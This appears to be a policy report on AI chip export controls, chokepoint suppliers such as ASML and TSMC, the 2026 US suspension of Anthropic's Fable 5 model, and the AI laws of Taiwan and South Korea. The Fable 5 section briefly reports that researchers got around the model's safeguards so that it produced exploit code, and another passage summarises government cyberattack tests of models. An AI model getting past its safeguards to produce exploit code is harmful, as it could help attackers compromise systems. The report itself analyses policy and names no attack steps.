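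The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest sign that the United States fears losing chip customers. The rule would have capped sales to many friendly countries, and both the chip industry and allied governments protested. The administration dropped it before its main obligations took effect, so no buyer had yet been forced to find another supplier. Like Delaware, the United States responded to the prospect of losing customers, but the protests may not have been decisive, because a new president with different views had also just taken office.

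The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), where it gives the aim as stopping Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That is very low compared with the cluster of 100,000 processors that Woodward and Rogoyski describe in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) as the normal unit of frontier compute.

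The threshold applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a Chinese customer's work among them. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many sales to companies with American headquarters. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore face stricter treatment than an American-owned one. This gives a host jurisdiction a reason to prefer American tenants, whatever its views on AI safety.

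### What American suppliers lost

In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what export controls cost the companies that must obey them. They identified 732 Chinese organisations, including 497 companies, on three US government lists that restrict or complicate sales to particular buyers. They used a database of business relationships to find those companies' American suppliers, and compared them with unaffected suppliers of similar size in the same industry and period.

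American suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as the law intended. They also became more likely to drop unlisted Chinese customers and less likely to take on new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared being held liable if these customers passed the goods on to a listed company. The commercial damage therefore went well beyond the sales the government had restricted.

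The suppliers did not find replacements, as they formed no more new relationships with customers at home or in friendly countries in the three years after a listing than similar firms did. When the government announced a listing, their share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability and employment fell too, and banks tightened their lending to them. Investment did not fall significantly, which suggests that the companies still expected to do well in the long run.

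Listed Chinese companies replaced some of their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from existing suppliers in third countries. ASML, for example, benefited until the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted its exports too.

The $130 billion may overstate the lasting damage. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later study of American mutual funds, found that funds sold the affected suppliers' shares and that the prices then recovered. Prices may have recovered because the selling stopped, in which case part of the initial fall had little to do with the companies' prospects. But the recovery in share prices doesn't necessarily mean that the suppliers regained the customers they had lost.

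Many of these suppliers were also not chokepoints. Their Chinese customers could turn to other sellers, as the theory predicts for a supplier without a near-monopoly. TSMC's customers would find that much harder. But a 2.5 percent loss to a limited number of firms matters little to the American economy, whereas TSMC alone makes up more than a third of the value of Taiwan's stock market. Taiwan's government would have to take a loss of the same proportion far more seriously.

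### Nvidia in China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. In October he said it had fallen to zero. Huang was campaigning for permission to sell, so he had a reason to exaggerate the loss, but nobody disputes that it was very large.

American suppliers first lost Chinese customers because the American government forbade the sales. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that after Washington approved limited exports of the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese AI laboratories from buying it, even though it was better than the Chinese chips available to them. Beijing wanted the laboratories' orders to go to Chinese chipmakers. A country's government can therefore keep out a supplier that stopped selling there and later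 tries to return.

It is less clear that the customers wanted to leave. Some kept using Nvidia's chips in data centres outside China, a trade that the November 2026 rule is meant to restrict. Nvidia's share of sales inside China does not include those chips, so some of the lost demand probably moved for a time to host jurisdictions such as Malaysia and Singapore instead of to Chinese chipmakers. The new rule will be a harder test of whether Chinese developers can manage without American technology.

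Chinese chip production has grown, but it is unclear how far it can replace Nvidia. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has almost caught up with Samsung in market share, but its sales include many older types of chip, and TSMC's share is more than thirteen times as large as SMIC's. Beijing's policy on Nvidia's H200 is perhaps a better guide, because the government would not have needed to discourage purchases of American chips if Chinese ones were already as good.

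Chinese laboratories have done well despite these limits, though they have not caught up everywhere. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government evaluators tested how well it could carry out cyberattacks. In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models averaged about 20 successes. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

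Those tests were run with the closed models' safeguards off, so ordinary users would see a smaller gap. They also can't show how good Kimi K3 would have been if Moonshot could have bought any chips it wanted. Chip controls could explain a remaining gap, but so could American laboratories having more money and experience.

### Whether to sell or withhold

Americans who want to sell argue that customers who build on American technology will keep needing it, and that cutting them off will lead them to fund a rival. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that three years of restrictions drove China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry and then give its models away. They point to OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to different AI models. Chinese open-weight models there rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Chatham House's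 *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already weakened the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

The OpenRouter figures are limited evidence that export controls drive customers away. They leave out many large companies, which buy access directly from a developer. Open-weight models are also cheap, so price-conscious users would have had reason to switch to them even without export controls. The rise in their use does show that people who want an alternative have one.

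Supporters of withholding chips argue that Chinese developers lack computing power most, and that selling them chips would help a military rival build capable models sooner. Delaying that may be worth the lost sales. Crosignani and colleagues cite economic theory in which controls can benefit a dominant country overall even though they destroy some value for its companies, and a model in which comprehensive semiconductor restrictions raise domestic welfare.

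Beijing's response to the H200 weakens the case for selling chips to China. If China's government is determined to avoid dependence on American chips, sales will do little to create it. Chinese laboratories might use imported chips to improve their models now while the government continues to build up domestic chipmakers. The case for selling would then apply better to countries such as India or Brazil, which have no comparable industry to protect.

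People who expect the next three years of AI development to be decisive will care more about slowing a rival than about Nvidia's market share in 2035, while those who expect a contest lasting decades have more reason to worry about the substitutes that restrictions encourage. Taiwan has to worry about those substitutes even if it expects the next few years to be decisive, because it needs its customers to depend on it for as long as China threatens the island.

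### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States imposed an export control on an AI model that customers around the world were already using. The American developer Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems against attack.

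On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either version. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department did this through a letter telling the company that it needed a licence. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Businesses in allied countries lost the models without warning.

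The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. In the company's tests, less capable models could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, and the government has not published its letter. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible motive, a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but says this account rests on a single source.

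The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them. OpenAI, its main American competitor, was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

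G7 leaders met in France in mid-June, a few days after the order, while both versions were still switched off. Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched off access, and promised more money for French AI. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset". Macron led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the best models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that these partners could be countries or companies, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington. The dependent governments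 therefore first asked for their access back, while making plans to depend on it less.

Competitors saw the order as an opportunity. The day after it, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised that users anywhere could download it and run it on their own machines. Japan's Sakana AI promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order, but training a leading model takes much longer than a day, so the order probably changed Z.ai's advertising more than its plans.

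There is little evidence yet of how many customers left for good. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says some countries may turn to Chinese products. Neither gives figures for lost sales. Customers had been without the models for less than three weeks, long enough to frighten a company but too short for it to rebuild its software around another supplier.

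Satellite navigation suggests how such fears may play out over a longer period. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) until 2000, and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each paid for its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel with AI, because even an ally can't fully trust a promise of continued access. However, Europe's Galileo only began offering services in 2016, and most receivers now use it alongside GPS. Customers who build an alternative may therefore keep using the original for many years.

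Countries that want independence from American models will also need more chips. The European Union plans four or five large computing centres with about 100,000 processors each, and will have to import the processors. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 percent had a foreign partner, usually an American one. Distrust of American AI models could therefore hurt the companies that develop them but bring Nvidia and TSMC more business, at least until somebody else can make comparable hardware.

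### Cut-offs and safety conditions

The foreign governments that protested in June objected to losing access, not to controls on dangerous models. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, and called on democracies to regulate advanced AI together. A trusted-partner scheme would also attach conditions to access. This is some evidence that customers will accept safety requirements from a supplier that treats them fairly, although the politicians speaking at the summit would not have to pay for compliance themselves.

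The government's choice of legal tool made the reaction worse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to improvise with powers such as export controls. Export controls single out foreigners, whereas a law requiring testing before release would have applied to Fable 5's American and foreign users alike. It would also have given the company a standard to meet before hundreds of millions of people came to rely on the model.

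A safety condition should also drive away fewer customers than a refusal to sell, because customers can meet the condition and keep buying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer plans to buy $10 billion of chips. Meeting the supplier's safety condition would cost $50 million, and the next-best supplier would charge $12 billion for the same computing power. The developer would save almost $2 billion by complying. If the supplier refused to sell at all, the developer would have to pay the extra $2 billion or cut back its plans.

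But the developer may suspect that the supplier will one day use the condition as an excuse to refuse delivery. If it sees a 5 percent chance of that, and a refusal would cost it $50 billion in lost business, the expected loss is $2.5 billion. The $50 million cost of compliance was too small to make the developer switch, but adding this expected loss makes the other supplier the better choice.

The satellite case fits this reasoning, because buyers who could still get licences worried that the licences would arrive late or not at all. The reasoning also fits the American suppliers that dropped customers when no rule required them to. Chinese buyers distrust tracking features on American chips for a similar reason. By contrast, there is little sign that ordinary safety requirements drive customers away. Anthropic says that many users found Fable 5's original safeguards too broad, yet the company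 made them stricter to bring the model back. China requires security assessments and registration before a company offers an AI model to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. Chinese models gained foreign users during the same period, though people abroad who download an open-weight model don't have to follow those rules.

No supplier has yet made chip sales depend on how safely the buyer develops AI, so we can only guess how much business such a condition would lose. The loss would probably depend as much on how the condition was designed as on how strict it was. If Taiwan published the safety tests in advance, applied them to every buyer and gave developers time to correct failures, its customers could plan for the requirement. If a minister could instead halt deliveries overnight under an unpublished standard, even developers that already ran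 safety tests would have reason to look for chips elsewhere.

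## Who decides when a small supplier restricts chip sales?

Between 2022 and 2024 the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling many of its machines to China, while Chinese companies were buying more of them than ever. Taiwan has since barred its companies from supplying Huawei and SMIC without a permit, and it plans to make unauthorised exports of AI chips to China a crime. Governments whose main fear was losing customers would be unlikely to do this. The United States had pressed both governments to act.

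These measures are all security controls, not AI safety rules, but they show what a small supplier does when its patron and some of its customers want opposite things.

### The machines in dispute

The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on China, credits pressure from the first Trump administration for that decision, in the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026). The later negotiations concerned deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, an older technology that uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, and passes it through a thin layer of water to sharpen the image.

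A single exposure on an immersion machine can't print the finest patterns, but a chipmaker can print one layer in two, three or four exposures, a method called multi-patterning. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the results. SMIC sold chips of the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 without any EUV machines. Its next process reportedly costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, and as few as a fifth of the chips work, but Chinese companies have been willing to pay. The Dutch company ASML makes about 90 percent of immersion machines, and its only competitor is Nikon of Japan, so the Netherlands had something close to a chokepoint for these machines too.

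### From the American request to the Dutch rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and then asked its allies to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November that the Americans could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023. By the end of that month the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had reached a deal, which they never published.

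Dylan says the rules that followed sort immersion machines by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it. A lower number is better, because multi-patterning fails if successive exposures don't line up.

| Date | Government | What the rule restricted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less |
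| October 2023 | United States | ASML machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer would use them for advanced chips |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres |
| December 2024 | United States | Re-export of ASML machines from third countries |

The Dutch rule of June 2023 covered ASML's three best immersion models. Four months later, the United States claimed authority over two less advanced ones, although a Dutch company made them in the Netherlands. The Dutch government then adopted identical limits, the American claim over those two models lapsed, and ASML needed its licences for them from the Dutch government instead of the United States.

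### How American law applies to a Dutch machine

One of the two main ways the United States applies its export rules to foreign goods depends on what the product contains. A foreign machine bound for China normally falls under American rules only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, a threshold called the de minimis level. If a €60 million machine contains €3 million of such parts, their share is 5 percent and the seller needs no American licence. The October 2023 rule lowered the threshold to zero for certain immersion machines, so a single controlled part was enough to bring one under American rules.

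The other way is the foreign direct product rule, which can cover a product made with American technology or software, however few American parts it contains. ASML could hardly avoid the rule, because it makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, its subsidiary Cymer builds their light sources in San Diego, and its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The chips inside the machines come from American companies that design them with American software. In December 2024, the Commerce Department used the rule to cover machines already outside the Netherlands, so that a factory in a third country could not simply ship one on to China.

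To follow the example of Thales's ITAR-free satellites, ASML would have to replace its technology as well as its parts, which would take far longer. Even so, some American officials worried that heavy use of the rule would lead allies to redesign their products without American components.

The American rule also lowered the cost of a matching Dutch rule. If ASML could otherwise sell €1 billion of machines to China, a Dutch ban would lose the company that €1 billion. Once the United States has blocked the sale, a matching Dutch rule costs almost nothing extra, and it gives the Dutch government back some control over licences. A patron that can act directly can therefore reduce what its ally loses by agreeing. According to Dylan, the American rule also gave the Dutch some protection from Chinese retaliation, since they could say that Washington had coerced them.

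### What ASML lost

For the first two years, the restrictions helped ASML's business. Dylan reports that China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, as Chinese chipmakers bought machines while they still could. China's share of immersion machine sales rose more steeply.

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | China's share of its immersion sales |
|---|---|---|
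| 2022 | 14% | 26% |
| 2023 | 29% | 45% |
| 2024 | More than a third | 70% |
| 2025 | 33% | |
| 2026 (company's forecast) | About 20% | |

The 2024 figures come from AEI, the 2025 figure from Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*, and the forecast from Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). AEI calculates that Chinese buyers took about 90 of the 129 advanced immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

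In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping restricted models to China until January 2024, and ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, complained to ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, and Rutte reportedly also reprimanded him. The Dutch revoked licences for two of the models in January. One former American official told Dylan that a commitment had somehow been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". So the United States largely decided what the Dutch would restrict, while commercial interests had some influence over how soon.

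China's share of the company's sales has fallen sharply since late 2025, but total sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 because the AI boom had increased orders from other countries. Net profit was €5 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. This fits the prediction that a chokepoint supplier keeps the customers it has not restricted, but it is a weak test because those customers had no other source of EUV machines and no reason to object to rules aimed at China. China is working on a substitute, and AEI cites a report that SMIC is testing the country's first home-made immersion machine.

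### Whether ASML gave the Dutch any leverage

Dylan interviewed former officials to find out whether Dutch control of ASML had changed what the United States did. ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as a small country could have, so if it gave the Dutch little leverage, weaker chokepoints should give the countries that control them even less.

Some evidence suggests that the Dutch did have leverage. Washington restricted its own equipment makers first, at some cost to them, and a senior Commerce Department official publicly called this a "down payment" to show allies that America would share the burden. The Dutch also took five months after the January deal to write their first rule. Dylan doubts that either fact proves much. The United States would not have adopted the 2022 controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking, and the two sides had agreed on the timetable in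 advance.

US officials could have used the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the start, and one of them called it a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked why they had waited, most cited the Biden administration's commitment to its alliances, and none of the former US officials mentioned a risk of Dutch retaliation. If the Dutch had held back EUV machines, they would have ruined ASML's business along with America's chip supply, and the United States could then have retaliated through finance or defence.

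Dylan concludes from this that a middle power has leverage only if it meets three conditions. It has to control an input that the leading powers can't easily replace. Withholding that input has to hurt the leading power more than the middle power. And the middle power has to be able to withstand retaliation, in the same industry or another, for as long as the dispute is likely to last. The Netherlands met only the first condition. Taiwan probably does no better, because stopping chip deliveries would wreck its main industry and the United States could respond by delaying weapons shipments.

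The study is limited to a few weeks of research and a small set of interviews about a single negotiation. The American officials all served in an administration that prized alliances, and several now wish they had pushed harder, so they may understate whatever caution they felt at the time. The Dutch also never made a threat, so the officials can't tell us much about how they would have reacted to one. But the American account is plausible, and the copied technical limits in the Dutch rule support it. A former American official said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". Dutch attitudes to China were hardening anyway, though Dutch policy had focused on dependence on Chinese imports rather than on exports.

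If goodwill towards allies protected the Dutch, they had reason to worry about an administration or a Congress that felt less of it.

### The fight over servicing and older machines

In April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). Under current Dutch rules, ASML needs a licence to send its more advanced immersion machines to certain Chinese companies, but it can still sell to others. The bill would cover every immersion machine and the whole of China, according to *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026). The bill sets a period for diplomacy, after which the United States would impose the restrictions itself.

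The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold. According to AEI, immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's engineers often do this on site in China. A lithography supplier therefore keeps some control over its product after delivery, which a chip supplier mostly does not. This is also why the proposal alarms the Dutch, who still allow servicing. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

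This time the Dutch government has resisted. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby members of Congress, a step he called "exceptional", according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that in November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. A week later, Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to". He also said the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass.

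Supporters had hoped to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill in December. Sjoerdsma planned another urgent trip to Washington that month, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might delay the act until 2027.

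A small supplier will resist its patron when it stands to lose enough by complying. The Dutch have done so by lobbying and by bringing in the European Union, whose market is much larger than theirs. There are no reports that they have threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers, although in chokepoint theory that would be their strongest leverage.

### Taiwan's blacklist and the South African reversal

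In June 2025, Taiwan began requiring its companies to get government permission to do business with Huawei or SMIC. The United States had been telling Taiwan for years that Huawei was helping China's armed forces, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling" to the United States.

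Later that year Taiwan tried using chips for its own purposes, restricting exports to South Africa because that country wanted to move Taiwan's de facto embassy. It reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to turn semiconductors into a weapon, though it would have to respond if others harmed its interests. The deputy foreign minister, Francois Wu, similarly said at the September 2026 trade show that Taiwan uses technology to connect with the world and "not to control it", according to AsiaOne.

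South Africa is not a major buyer of AI chips, so lost sales there can't explain why Taiwan retreated so quickly. Taiwan may have worried more about how other countries would see the curb. A supplier that cuts off one country over a diplomatic quarrel gives its other customers a reason to build factories at home. This explanation would fit the argument that a chokepoint state has to reassure its customers, but a two-day episode is weak evidence, and the government may have found another way to make its point.

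### The plan to make chip smuggling a crime

Sending Nvidia's best chips to China without an American licence is not in itself a crime under Taiwan's law, so Taiwanese prosecutors have to charge suspected smugglers with some other crime, usually false paperwork. They made their first known detentions in May 2026. In August they charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and the American server maker Super Micro, with using false documents to send 74 servers to China through Japan and Indonesia, according to *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026). Customs officers seized another 56 servers before they could be shipped.

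In June, Bloomberg reported that Taiwan was considering a much broader control as part of its trade talks with the United States. It would cover sales to every customer in China, not just the companies on the blacklist, and would probably apply to chips above a certain processing power, as the American rules do. Bloomberg also reported that leaders in Taipei were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest, and had not decided how closely to follow American policy. A week later, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told legislators that his ministry had begun revising the law but needed other departments to agree, according to TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴* (2026).

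In October, Kung made the connection with trade explicit. He said that Taiwan was bringing some of its controls into line with American ones because of promises it had made in February, when it signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States. Under that agreement, Washington cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent in return for, among other things, investment in the American technology industry. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that once AI servers and advanced chips are on Taiwan's control list, smugglers will face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. But *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, notes that Kung gave no starting date.

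*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that in November the economy ministry was planning to align Taiwan's rules with the foreign direct product rule. Like the Netherlands in 2024, Taiwan would be writing into its own law a restriction that the United States already applied to Taiwanese companies.

As of early December 2026, the broader controls were still a plan. *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that on 6 December the ministry said it was "reviewing supporting measures" to expand controls under the trade agreement and the law, but gave no details. The ministry was also discussing the plans with companies. Its statement came two days after Nvidia disclosed that it was re-examining some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan. On 8 December, Kung promised to punish illegal shipments severely.

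Some people in Taiwan expect the controls to hurt. *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites industry insiders who told the *United Daily News* that compliance costs would rise. *經濟部擬擴大高階晶片出口管制* (林, 2026) reports a scholar's warning that chip controls could make Taiwan's economic growth in 2027 less certain. Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1 percent on the first trading day after Nvidia's disclosure. The controls can't explain much of that drop, because Nvidia had also delayed its quarterly report and announced a board investigation, but it shows how exposed Taiwan is to trouble in the chip industry.

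Taiwan has not agreed to everything the United States has asked for. A researcher there, quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026), advised the government to close gaps in its blacklist by reviewing companies that the United States listed before 2022, instead of automatically adopting every American listing.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan was part of the January 2023 deal and restricted a broader range of chipmaking equipment than the Netherlands did, giving up sales of older lithography tools and other kinds of equipment. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says both countries acted partly in response to American pressure while trying to limit Chinese retaliation. Japan also restricted sales of chip materials to South Korea in 2019, for its own reasons. A supplier can therefore sometimes restrict sales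 without a request from a more powerful ally, though it may find it easier to act alone against a smaller neighbour than against the United States.

In South Korea much of the restriction has come directly from American law. Since December 2024 the United States has required a licence for sales to China of high-bandwidth memory made abroad, including Samsung's and SK hynix's, without Seoul having to pass a law. Both companies also run large memory factories in China and depend on American permission to equip them. South Korea and Japan have joined a US chip pact that Taiwan supports, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*.

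### What a patron's demands do to the rules

The Netherlands gave up sales mainly because the United States asked it to. Taiwan probably did the same, but this is less certain because China threatens to invade the island, which gives Taiwan its own reasons to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces. However, Taiwan blacklisted Huawei only years after the first American warnings, and it moved towards a general control as part of a trade negotiation. That timing is hard to explain if Taiwan acted only for its own security.

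The Netherlands and Taiwan both tightened their rules, which counts against the simple claim that dependence makes a state's rules permissive. In the earlier model, the explanation is P, the patron's reward or punishment, which can outweigh the loss of customers. Taiwan's reward included a 15 percent tariff, but that rate may not be secure. In September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said chip tariffs were coming for companies that don't make chips in America.

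Each restriction on Chinese buyers also weakens Taiwan's silicon shield a little, because it gives China less to lose from an attack. Taiwan has accepted this risk to strengthen its ties with Washington, which suggests that its leaders trust American support more than Chinese restraint.

Fear of losing customers delayed the Dutch rules, made Taiwan's leaders uneasy and now drives the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act. But it mostly affected timing, exemptions and servicing, while the United States set the main direction. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, describes European firms as choosing between access to the Chinese market and alignment with American policy. So far, their governments have mostly chosen alignment.

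The same governments would probably find AI safety conditions harder to adopt. The chip controls blocked sales to Chinese buyers, whom Washington wanted to cut off, and left American companies free to order as much as before. A safety condition on Taiwanese chips would mainly affect American developers, who are TSMC's best customers and have influence in Washington. Unless the American government wanted such a condition, both it and those customers would press Taiwan not to impose one.

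## What AI safety rules have chokepoint jurisdictions adopted?

Taiwan and South Korea each brought a general law on AI into force in January 2026. South Korea's law places direct duties on private companies, including a safety duty for developers of very large models, but the government has put off most fines for at least a year. Taiwan's law places no direct duties on private companies, and Japan's has no penalties. The Netherlands comes under the EU AI Act, which is by far the strictest of the four laws.

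In a rough comparison, chokepoint jurisdictions as a group do not have weaker rules on general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) than similar places without a chokepoint, though Taiwan's law is very mild. The comparison uses *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). If fear of losing chip customers made governments lenient, the chokepoint jurisdictions should have weaker rules.

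### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Taiwan's legislature passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. Most of its 20 articles are instructions to the government. Ministries must respect seven principles, including privacy, safety, transparency and accountability. They must also support AI companies with subsidies, tax incentives and "sandboxes", where firms can test products under relaxed rules, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*.

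The articles on harm in Taiwan's AI Basic Act leave most of the detail for later. *The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act* (Yu, Hsieh and Liu, 2026) explains that the digital ministry must promote a framework for classifying AI risks, and that other ministries should base their sector rules on it. High-risk products must carry a notice or warning, and public bodies must assess the risks of the AI they use. The government must also settle who is liable when a high-risk system causes harm. But the Act doesn't require a company that trains a large model in Taiwan to test it or report accidents, and it sets no fines.

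Two articles of Taiwan's AI Basic Act openly favour developers. Article 11 gives priority to new technologies where AI rules conflict with existing law, and Article 17 spares developers of high-risk applications from liability during research and development. In *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, Mok and Chu (2026) see these articles as a clear message to developers worldwide that Taiwan puts innovation first. A commentary in Taiwan News notes that enforcement still depends largely on laws unrelated to AI.

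Stricter rules could follow, because Article 18 gives the government 24 months, until January 2028, to write or revise the laws needed to carry out the Act. In July 2026 the digital ministry published its risk framework, which is guidance rather than law. Under the framework, ministries are to classify risks on an ongoing basis in fifteen domains, including AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

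Taiwan also has an AI Evaluation Center, which the digital ministry founded with two public research institutes. Yu and colleagues describe systematic tests of language models for weaknesses such as leaking private data or obeying malicious prompts. According to the Taiwan News commentary, no independent body is responsible for assessing AI risks before deployment. Both accounts can be right, since a centre may test models that companies submit without having any power over other models.

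### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024 with support from both main parties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with a decree that fills in the details. The table shows the three areas the act covers, as listed in Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The examples come from CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, and the duties come from the law firm Cooley (2026) and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

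| Category | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Systems that produce text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI; label the output |
| High-impact AI | Systems used in listed areas, such as public services and the assessment of schoolchildren | Manage risks, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records; try to assess effects on fundamental rights |
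| High-performance AI | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's safety or rights | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; report to the science ministry on how this was done |

According to Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a system that is both high-performance and high-impact would have to meet both sets of requirements.

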